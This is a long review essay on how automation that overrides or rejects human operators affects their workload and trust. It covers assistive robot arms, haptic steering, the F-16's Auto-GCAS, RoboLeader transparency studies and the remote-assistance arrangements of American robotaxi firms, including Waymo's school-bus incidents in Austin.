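In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues studied ten people with spinal cord injuries. Unlike able-bodied volunteers, most of them could not pick up any of the six test objects without help. For three weeks they practised fetching the objects from two shelves with a robot arm. One group controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper, while the other clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm fetched it.

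The group with the automatic arm needed less time and fewer commands. On a questionnaire about how the device affected their lives, scored from −3 to +3, that group averaged 2.00 and the group that steered the arm averaged 2.19. Because the groups and the difference were small, the scores show only that the easier arm was not more satisfying. In exit interviews, participants saw the benefit of the automation, but those who had steered said they liked being in charge.

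Among people who used the automatic arm, those who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while the link was weak among those who steered (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's. That is plausible, but with so few participants, one more could change the correlations a lot.

The later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), reports that the time saving did not last. By the end of the study, the two groups took about equally long because the people who steered had improved with practice. The automatic arm still required significantly less effort. A short experiment with beginners may therefore overstate how much time automation saves, even if its finding about effort is correct.

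One response is to let people choose how much help they get. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, a pilot study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how a robot arm shared control with them. All seventeen settled on an arrangement. This approach, called adjustable autonomy, suits someone who will use the same arm every day, but an operator who meets a new hazard every few minutes has less opportunity to adjust the settings.

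### Controls that push back

With an ordinary joystick, an operator may learn that the machine disagrees only by watching the vehicle go somewhere unexpected. Haptic shared control sends the disagreement through the operator's hands. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle that the software has calculated, with a force that grows with the difference:

T = K · (θ_vehicle − θ_operator).

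Here T is the turning force, or torque, on the wheel, K is the stiffness, and the two θs are the angle the software has chosen and the angle the operator is holding the wheel at. If K is 0.2 newton metres per degree and the angles differ by 10°, the wheel pulls with 2 newton metres, which the operator can easily resist. If K is 1, the wheel pulls with 10 newton metres, and holding it against that pull for long would be tiring.

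The vehicle follows the actual position of the wheel, so it doesn't steer by a hidden average of the operator's and the software's commands. The software steers if the operator relaxes, but the operator can override it by holding the wheel firmly, as long as they are stronger than the motor. Operators can easily feel a conflict with the software but may not know its cause, because a tug to the left feels the same whether the software has detected a pedestrian or misread a shadow. Steering this way may also take less mental effort but more physical effort.

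When the operator is remote, the network delays the force on the wheel as well as the video. The operator may therefore feel a push away from an obstacle the vehicle has already passed, and any correction in response would arrive later still. A design that works well with the driver on board may need weaker force on the wheel or a lower speed when the driver is remote.

The effect of automation on workload is uncertain even for drivers on board. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found that the automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more. A remote driver who looks away from the screen loses the view and can't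 feel the car move, which could otherwise bring their attention back.

### The price when automation fails

All the reductions in workload so far come from automation that was working. When it fails, the operator has to do the task by hand, perhaps for the first time in a while.

Across eighteen experiments comparing levels of automation, routine performance improved as the machine did more (average rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). But the more the machine had been doing, the worse people performed when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34), and the worse their situation awareness was (−0.29). Workload tended to fall (−0.24), but not by a statistically significant amount. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A vehicle that overrides its operator is past this point because it chooses an action and carries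 it out, while one that only warns about an obstacle is on the safer side.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so their behaviour cannot be deduced from experiments. This is a reason not to use the correlations to predict what will happen in a particular control room, but it hardly justifies assuming that recovery there will go well.

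In principle, adaptive autonomy could keep operators in practice and aware of events by returning the task whenever they have time for it. The reconnaissance experiment could not test this, because once the target-recognition program came on, it stayed on until the mission ended. Operators never had to take the task back, and the researchers did not test what happened if the program failed. A performance trigger may even make recovery harder, because it gives help to operators who have lost track of the situation, and they are the least prepared to take over if the automation fails.

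Adaptive schemes also add work, since the operator has to keep track of who is doing what. If noticing a switch and adjusting to it took three seconds, the 15 switches per run in the Birmingham experiment with a real robot would have taken 45 of the run's 350 seconds. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off. The machine's behaviour is less predictable if it decides when to switch, but leaving the decision to the operator adds work, often when the operator is busiest. They suggest that the machine should at first either ask permission or announce that it will switch unless the operator objects, and that it should act without permission only in specific safety situations. Reading an announcement and deciding whether to object still take some attention.

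### Two recent tests of supervision

*Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis by Andersson and Othman (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines the burden on an operator when a vehicle asks for decisions. Thirty-three participants watched videos of a ground vehicle on a delivery run, with a second view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. In one ten-minute mission, the vehicle made every decision and participants could not intervene. In the other, it stopped at possible obstacles and asked participants whether it should continue or let them take over.

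Answering the vehicle's questions did not seem to burden the participants. There was no real difference in their ratings of mental workload, which were 6.3 out of 20 when the vehicle asked and 6.5 when it did not. They felt more responsible for the outcome when it asked (3.9 against 2.9 out of 7). Andersson and Othman recommend having the vehicle ask, partly for this reason.

But the participants never drove a vehicle. The video ended as soon as a participant chose to take over, so the ratings leave out the work that would have followed. The participants also had no second task, and ten minutes is short for a job in which boredom and fatigue build up over hours. The result applies to pressing a key in response to a vehicle's prompt, and provides little evidence about the workload of an operator who has to drive a vehicle out of difficulty and then hand it back.

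The drone's picture sometimes showed an obstacle missing from the ground vehicle's view. When this happened, participants took control 32 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the pictures agreed. Several were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was flying behind the ground vehicle. With two machines, the operator has to keep track of when each picture was taken as well as who is in charge. Andersson and Othman propose showing the time difference on the screen and adding a control for moving back and forth through the drone's video.

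*Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences* (Andersson, Laine and Okkonen, 2025) describes a much larger exercise in Finland, in which conscripts fought 48 simulated battles. In nearly all of them, a defending platoon had small unmanned ground vehicles, which five officers operated. In half of each group's battles, the soldiers could give the officers orders through a screen or by shouting. In the other half, the officers sat apart and played an artificial intelligence, and the soldiers could reach them only through the screen.

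The 458 people who answered the questionnaires were mostly neutral or favourable towards the "autonomous" vehicles, though their answers don't measure workload. Depending on the question, 26 to 54 per cent of the answers were positive and 5 to 17 per cent negative. Only 92 of the respondents had used the vehicles' commands directly. The others gave their opinion of fighting alongside the vehicles, and some said they felt safer with a machine out in front.

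Many of the soldiers' orders were so vague or badly put together that the officers misunderstood them, even with a human's understanding of language. Sorting this out would have required further questions and more delay. The officers and observers recommended orders in a fixed format, like those that soldiers use to call for artillery fire. The operator would still have to work out exactly what to ask for, whatever the vehicle could then do alone.

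The exercise also cannot show how much work a real autonomous system would save, because humans played the machine. Five officers did its work, and they found it difficult to watch several vehicles at once and to switch between them. They sometimes picked a vehicle that was in the wrong place for the task. A real system might do this work better, or it might make mistakes that a human would not.

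### Help that the operator does not want

In most of these experiments, the operator had no reason to refuse the help. An operator who lets a program identify targets has not had an order overruled, and one who clicks on a cup wants the arm to fetch it. A lower workload in such cases is not evidence that operators find it easier to work with a vehicle that overrides them.

Very few results concern help that goes against the operator's wishes, but the fork experiment produced some by accident. The camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrongly, and when people tried to correct the fork's position, the hindsight method kept moving it back to the wrong place. Some people managed the correction anyway. The researchers suggest that the software should detect this kind of struggle and reduce its help. They did not separately measure how much effort the struggle took.

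The French battery experiment and the Birmingham switching studies recorded outright conflicts, but neither isolates how an unwanted override affects workload. The French experiment had no conflict-free condition for comparison, and the Birmingham operators welcomed some of the software's switches and resisted others.

The closest test with a vehicle of realistic size is an American field experiment from September 2008, which Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues describe in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*. Thirteen soldiers riding in a moving armoured vehicle controlled an unmanned four-wheeled vehicle on a desert course of about 3.3 km. They tried three arrangements. In the first, they drove remotely all the way. In the second, the vehicle drove itself and they took over with the joystick at obstacles. In the third, they intervened by moving a target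 point 20 to 60 metres ahead of the vehicle, which then chose its own path to that point with its obstacle avoidance still on.

| Average per mission | Remote driving | Automation, with remote driving at obstacles | Automation, with a movable target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Share of the time under the soldier's control | 100% | 53% | 56% |
| Distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |

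Automation nearly halved the share of the time that the soldiers spent controlling the vehicle, but the missions took more than 40 per cent longer. Their time in control therefore fell by a quarter or less, from 1,004 seconds to about 757 in the second arrangement and about 825 in the third. The soldiers still valued the free time, and all of them said they would use the automatic driving in the field so that they could watch for roadside bombs.

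The vehicle could override the soldiers only when they steered it with the movable target point. They sometimes wanted to drive over obstacles the software tried to avoid, because they knew the vehicle could manage it or because a detour would give away its position. They described "fighting the bot" and complained that it kept stopping. They reported more frustration and rated their own performance lower than in the other two arrangements, but the other parts of the workload questionnaire showed no significant differences. They rated remote driving 9 out of 10, automatic driving 7 and the target point 4.

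Not all of that frustration came from overrides. A vehicle that takes its own route to the chosen point is doing what the operator ordered, even if the operator expected a different route. The researchers did not count how often the vehicle refused to go where a soldier was steering it. They partly blame the half-day training and the soldiers' background, since all thirteen were tank crewmen used to controlling their vehicles directly. With more practice, the soldiers might have resisted the automatic driving less. They asked for something simpler than the target point, a way to switch between automatic and remote driving without stopping the vehicle first.

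## How does an override change the operator's trust?

All thirteen soldiers in the American desert experiment said they would use the vehicle's automatic driving in the field. Their answer expresses trust, which is an attitude. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) define trust as the expectation that another party will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as looking away while the vehicle drives or letting an override stand when the controls would allow the operator to cancel it.

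How much an operator trusts a vehicle can differ from how much they rely on it. An operator with six other vehicles to watch may let one they distrust drive itself. Operators may also take over from a vehicle they trust because it is slow. Bender (2025) lists trust, workload, self-confidence and the automation's reliability among the influences on whether pilots use automation.

Trust is calibrated when the operator relies on the machine as much as its reliability warrants. Too much or too little trust can be fatal. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports an American safety committee's warning that over-reliance on the autopilot contributes to fatal crashes into terrain. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US Air Force slides, discusses a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four National Guardsmen as a case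 of reluctance to use automation.

Matching reliance to reliability is hard. Suppose 90 per cent of a vehicle's overrides are right. An operator who accepts them all is right 90 per cent of the time, but one who cancels a random tenth of them is right only 82 per cent of the time, because most of the cancelled overrides were right. To do better than 90 per cent, the operator has to learn where the vehicle tends to be wrong, for instance in tall grass.

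### A system that takes the controls from fighter pilots

The best-studied machine that takes control from a human is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or a hard turn has drained the blood from their brain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

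Auto-GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from an onboard elevation map. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the system takes over the instant the predicted path touches the profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, then gives control back. A conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre, and pilots can also switch the system off.

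In May 2016 a student pilot over the American Southwest passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The software had already begun the recovery when the student woke and pulled up as well. At first the instructor could not tell whether the software or the student had saved the aircraft. They worked it out later from the cockpit recording.

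The system's designers gave it three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because F-16 pilots often fly low or dive at the ground deliberately. A system that stepped in whenever the ground looked close would make the aircraft useless for its missions.

To find out what pilots would count as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call the result a "nuisance budget", which runs from the moment when pilots would no longer find a recovery premature to the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would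 still clear the ground.

The developers measured this budget in seconds, whereas earlier efforts had used height. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 m/s over flat ground and recovers by curving upwards at four times the acceleration of gravity. If we ignore the time it takes to roll upright, it needs about 15 m of height to level out from a 10° dive and about 510 m from a 60° dive. A system that took over at a fixed height of 300 m would act about eight seconds too early in the shallow dive and too late to prevent a crash in the steep one.

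The aircraft also has to pull up hard. If the aircraft in the 60° dive pulled up half as hard, it would need 1,020 m and would have to start about three seconds earlier, perhaps before the pilot would have reacted. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) therefore requires that the recovery use the largest command allowed and that the aircraft's lowest point just reach the edge of a predefined keep-out zone. The smoother safety filters for ground vehicles instead brake early so that they can brake gently. An operator may find such a filter more comfortable but also more of a nuisance.

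Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the same figures Hobbs and Li gave in November 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots, probably because the page is older. The system has also flown on the F-35 since 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 version.

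### What the pilots said

According to the Air Force slides, pilots met Auto-GCAS with "fierce resistance" even though it could save their lives. To study how that changed, Lyons, Ho and their colleagues surveyed and interviewed fifteen experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, in sessions of 20 to 60 minutes, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

The test pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Once they no longer worried about interference, they accepted the system much more readily. They also valued its reliability in testing, where, according to Shapiro, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Its roll and pull-up matched their own training. Two arrows on the head-up display move together as the aircraft nears the point of recovery, so the pilots could anticipate it.

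Test pilots are unusual because they help develop the system and can watch it work hundreds of times. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) interviewed the engineers and attribute part of the system's success to the close fit between the engineers' culture and the test pilots'. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed ordinary squadron pilots, who had no part in the design, during the first year of a field study and found that they generally received the system well. The wider research programme sampled about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018, according to slides shown to the National Academies.

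In an online survey of 142 squadron pilots published in 2016, only 17 (about 12 per cent) had experienced an override themselves. The rest had to base their trust on briefings, the arrows on the display and other pilots' stories. By May 2017 the Air Force had confirmed only four saves, so most of the overrides in the survey were not confirmed saves. Some may have been needless, and in others the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway.

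The effect of a needless activation is less certain than people often assume. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who said that one mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off, but this is one person's prediction about others. To test it, researchers would have to compare how often pilots switched the system off before and after a needless activation.

An analysis of survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots found a close link between how much they used the system and how useful they thought it was. This finding has a similar weakness, because the pilots reported both in the questionnaire, and people who praise a system may also overstate how much they use it.

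Even a record of when the system was on would be an imperfect measure of reliance. It would not distinguish pilots who fly exactly as before and keep Auto-GCAS on as insurance, as its designers intended, from pilots who dive lower because they rely on the software to pull up. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to dive lower, since the arrows show how close the aircraft is to the point of recovery. Such pilots would be overtrusting the system, because its designers expected it to prevent at most 98 per cent of past crashes of this kind.

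### Would a remote operator react in the same way?

An F-16 pilot has a strong reason to tolerate an override by Auto-GCAS, because the system may save the pilot's life. A remote operator has less at stake personally when an override keeps a vehicle out of a ditch. The vehicle's owner or people nearby benefit, while the operator bears the interruption and perhaps the blame for an unfinished job. But a needless override may also be less unpleasant for a remote operator, who doesn't feel a sudden 5 g pull.

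The typical conflict is different too. Auto-GCAS mainly helps unconscious or disoriented pilots, who rarely have a good competing plan. The operators of the French battery robot were alert and working towards a goal that the robot's software could not assess. A pilot also feels a recovery immediately, but most of the French operators did not know the battery rule had sent their robot home, so they could not use the event to judge how reliable the rule was.

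Communication delay means a remote vehicle can act in more situations without interfering with its operator. Suppose it takes a total of one second for video to reach the operator and a command to return, not counting the operator's reaction time. If a hazard appears with less than a second to spare, no command given in response can arrive in time, so the vehicle takes no useful choice away from the operator by acting. But the operator may not think about the delay and believe there was time to brake. Developers of remote vehicles therefore can't simply reuse a nuisance budget measured in a cockpit.

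*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares how people supervised the same automation in different situations. The aircraft was a small two-seat aeroplane that could fly with a pilot on board or under remote supervision. The Canadian company Ribbit flew it for about 200 hours between 2021 and 2023. Three test engineers and two test pilots later watched the recordings and estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the automation at each moment. They also estimated how much trust they needed to let it continue. The paper's model predicts that a human will take over when trust falls below that threshold.

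During taxiing, the threshold was generally low because the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during take-off, when the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disconnects the automation, and was highest during landing. In cruise, the automation held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the test pilot. Trust gradually rose.

Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing as well, but mainly because the automation braked and accelerated more gently than they liked. The model represents this impatience as a rise in the trust threshold. This keeps the model consistent, but it obscures the difference between impatience and distrust, since a pilot who wants to reach the runway sooner has not necessarily lost confidence in the automation.

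In some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth so engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, although they knew the automation had finer control. A remote operator might also prefer to make risky movements personally, even with a worse view and a slower connection.

The trust curves are weak evidence because the five people produced them after the flights, using signs such as body language and disconnections. Using low trust to explain a disconnection is circular if that disconnection is part of the evidence for low trust. The hand over the switch is more informative because the cameras recorded it at the time. Attention is another sign of reliance that does not depend on the pilot's own account. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) tests ways to help pilots divide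 their attention between monitoring the automation and their other tasks.

### False alarms and misses

A machine can lose an operator's trust by interfering when nothing is wrong or by giving no warning when something is. Researchers have studied both kinds of error with RoboLeader, a software agent from the US Army Research Laboratory that coordinates a team of robots and suggests new routes to the operator when conditions change.

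In an experiment published in 2012, Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes had people manage four ground robots with advice from a system called RoboLeader. The advice was either 60 or 90 per cent reliable. Its errors were mostly false alarms (recommending unnecessary route changes) for some participants and mostly misses (failing to recommend necessary ones) for others. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation.

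All of these tasks require searching the screen, and false alarms and misses give operators different reasons to search it. After many false alarms, an operator learns to check each recommendation before accepting it, or to ignore recommendations altogether. After many misses, the operator has to keep watching the map even when the agent recommends nothing. A single trust rating doesn't capture this difference, since two operators might both rate the agent 4 out of 7 when one no longer trusts the recommendations it makes and the other no longer trusts it to make one when needed.

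The priorities of Auto-GCAS favor misses over false alarms. This suits an alert pilot, who avoids most crashes without help, but it suits a remote operator less well if the vehicle can detect hazards that the operator's camera cannot, because the operator won't catch what the vehicle misses. When hazards are rare, eliminating misses usually means accepting many more false alarms.

### How much of its reasoning should the machine show?

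An operator who knows why the agent recommends a route can check whether the reason is sound. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether such explanations stop people from accepting bad advice. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed one and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible events along the route, and a commander sent messages about activity there. The agent, RoboLeader, sometimes recommended a detour, which participants had to accept or reject.

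Each participant saw one of three amounts of explanation. The researchers measured reliance by counting how often people accepted a wrong recommendation, and trust with a separate questionnaire. They also counted rejections of correct recommendations, because otherwise a participant who rejected everything would look perfectly vigilant.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their present route but none about the detour. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its recommendations uncritically. But when the agent explained more, adding information that was open to interpretation, participants became more complacent again, performed worse and calibrated their trust less well.

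Suppose, for example, that the agent recommends a detour because of a reported roadblock. The operator can compare that reason with the commander's message. If the agent adds that the report is two hours old, the operator has to judge whether the roadblock is still there, with nothing to base the judgement on. The operator may then accept the recommendation because that is easier than making the judgement.

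In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. The ambiguous addition still seemed to do harm, since performance fell and people decided faster. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings can reduce the harm from confusing explanations, so these results do not mean that operators should see less. An operator who is told "obstacle ahead" benefits more from the camera picture that triggered the alert than from a longer sentence about it. The results also come from recommendations that waited for approval, whereas in an emergency the operator may have no time to read an explanation before the override. In that case, the explanation can only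 affect whether the operator cancels the override or trusts the next one.

### Trust after a failure or a refusal

According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, but any mistake quickly erodes their trust. This loss can be temporary. In *The More You Know*, Kraus (2019) describes two driving-simulator experiments in which trust rose over the first interactions, fell when the car malfunctioned or handed control to the driver, and recovered as the automated drive continued. In the second experiment, drivers who had received fuller information about the system showed no temporary drop in trust after a malfunction.

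Trust that stays level after a malfunction may or may not be calibrated. Drivers who already knew that the car had trouble with a certain situation had no reason to trust it less when it failed there. But an explanation that merely reassured them would also keep their trust level. Whether they watched the road more closely the next time would help distinguish the two cases.

The car in these experiments gave control to the driver rather than taking it away, as an override does. A flight-simulator experiment comes closer to a vehicle correcting its orders. In one version, the automated pilot followed a series of waypoints, and the human had to take over to keep it from flying over enemy ships that could damage the aircraft. In the other, it steered around the ships on its own, using control barrier functions like those in the safety filters described earlier. In this second version, the aircraft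 suffered less damage and the team performed more predictably, but missions took longer. Participants viewed the automated pilot favourably when it succeeded and adjusted their trust when it failed.

Those participants wanted to avoid the ships, so the automation changed the path to serve their goal. An operator whose order a robot has refused may feel differently, and may look for someone to blame. In *Who Should I Blame?*, a 2006 laboratory experiment, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that when a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame and took less themselves. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. An explanation might therefore stop an operator from suspecting a colleague after an unexpected refusal without restoring trust in the vehicle.

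A correct refusal is also hard to recognise. If a robot stops for a thin cable that the camera does not show, the operator may count the stop as a mistake. If eight of a vehicle's ten overrides are justified but the operator can confirm only four of them, the vehicle will seem to have been right four times out of ten, and an operator who reasons sensibly from that record will trust it too little. The F-16 instructor needed the cockpit recording to learn what had saved his student, and a remote operator may also need to see the vehicle's sensor data afterwards.

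An operator of several vehicles also has to decide whether one bad override is a reason to trust the others less. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable uncrewed aircraft from unreliable ones. Judging each aircraft separately is the right response if a single aircraft has a faulty sensor. But if the fault is in software that the whole fleet runs, the operator should become more cautious about every vehicle, including those that have made no mistakes.

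## How do robotaxis treat the advice of remote humans?

A fighter pilot gives commands, and the aircraft occasionally departs from them. A robotaxi, by contrast, drives itself and usually starts the exchange by sending a question to a remote human when it is unsure. It may then follow the answer or reject it. The fullest public account of this arrangement comes from seven American companies, which replied in February and March 2026 to fourteen questions from Senator Edward Markey. Their letters explain the systems' design but contain very little data on how well they work.

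### Who may do what

Six of the companies told the senator that their remote staff give advice and do not drive. Tesla is the exception.

| Company | What the remote human may do | What the vehicle's software may do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer a question or suggest a path | Use the advice or reject it |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Act on it only if and when it finds a safe way |
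| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | Reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Carry it out only if it is safe at that moment |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that could create a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decide whether and how to follow the guidance |
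| Tesla | Advise, change the path, move the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it | Grant direct control, then cap the speed at 10 mph |

Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if no human answers their requests, for instance by pulling off the freeway on their own.

Motional's procedure leaves more of the planning to the car. In one example from Motional's letter, the car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the remote human a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The human can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blocked area. Before the car moves, its software checks the surroundings again, and the car stays put if an object is in the way.

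May Mobility's three options match three of the steps from suggesting to taking over: refusing, modifying and delaying. In an example of delaying from Waymo's letter, a remote human suggested a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the human proposed merging back into the road, and the car did so.

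Strictly speaking, a car that rejects advice is not overriding anyone, because the human never gave a command. Advice is harder to distinguish from a command when it is a complete path that the human expects the car to follow. Either way, a route-checking planner like the one described earlier rejects the advice.

Tesla's remote staff have more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and change its destination. If everything else fails, they can drive it. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants them access, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets a car stuck in a bad place move promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover it.

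Waymo has a much narrower tool for a similar problem. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a delivery van that is blocking most of a narrow street. Its request for help would go roughly like this:

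1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even if it could proceed confidently.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that kind of task. Agents don't watch particular cars between requests.
3. The car's data reach the agent. The median delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff in the Philippines.
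4. The agent looks at the scene and suggests a path. Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting by its own judgement. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before the agent replies.
5. If the question is still open, the agent's suggestion travels back, which takes about another 150 or 250 milliseconds.
6. The car checks the suggested path against its current surroundings, then follows it or rejects it.

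Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds". If the agent takes four seconds to look and respond, the total is 4.3 seconds with an agent in Michigan and 4.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. Most of the delay therefore comes from the human, and using overseas staff lengthens it by less than 5 per cent.

The check in the last step matters because the agent's suggestion may be based on outdated video. If the agent watches the video until replying, the latest image they used is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds old when the reply reaches the car. If they decided at first glance, that image is more than four seconds old, and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 20 m in four seconds.

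The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which presents the results of the senator's inquiry, compares the companies' transmission delays:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case reported |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the human, 80 ms back | – |
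| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. That limit should be looser, since the car brakes and swerves by itself while it waits for advice. Tesla's missing delay figure is the most important gap in the table because only Tesla's staff remotely drive cars on public roads.

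Waymo also argues that network layout matters more than physical distance, and points out that its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The senator's staff reply that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer, and they have the better argument on this point. Light in an optical fibre takes about 8 milliseconds to cover 1,000 miles, too little to show up in a rounded figure of 150 milliseconds. It takes about 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 12,000 km from the Philippines to the western United States, which is more than half of the extra delay. But an extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters when the human needs several seconds to answer.

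### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next.

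The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The robotaxi sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

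Waymo's right to reject advice was of little use here because the car had asked about the thing it was unsure of. When an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with evidence from its own sensors, such as a cyclist about to cross. In Austin the lane ahead may well have been clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Whether the car was allowed to use the lane depended on the signals, which it had just asked the human about.

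Suppose the car's software estimated a 50 per cent chance that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance drops to 5 per cent, and the software has no reason to think the agent is wrong. If the software had been 90 per cent sure that the signals were active, the same "No" would still leave a 32 per cent chance. A car that kept its own estimate in the calculation would then stay put or ask someone else. The NTSB's account does not include the car's estimate.

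Even a 5 per cent chance that the bus's signals are active may be too high. At that level, driving on makes sense only if passing a bus with active signals is less than 19 times as harmful as a short needless wait, which is hard to believe when children are boarding. A second "No" from another agent would lower the chance to about 0.3 per cent if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which is doubtful if both are looking at the same poor picture. A simpler rule would have the car wait until its own cameras showed the stop arms folded away, though this would mean some long waits behind parked buses.

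*Remote Back Seat Operators* uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff also ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in Michigan. Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence, and only overseas staff may use a foreign one. The usual delay to Michigan is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. Perhaps the agent misread the picture, or assumed from the passing traffic that the signals were off. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published its account on 3 March 2026.

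### A different fault with the same result

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before that morning, but the earlier incidents had a different cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, traces them to the car's own software. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were blocking it.

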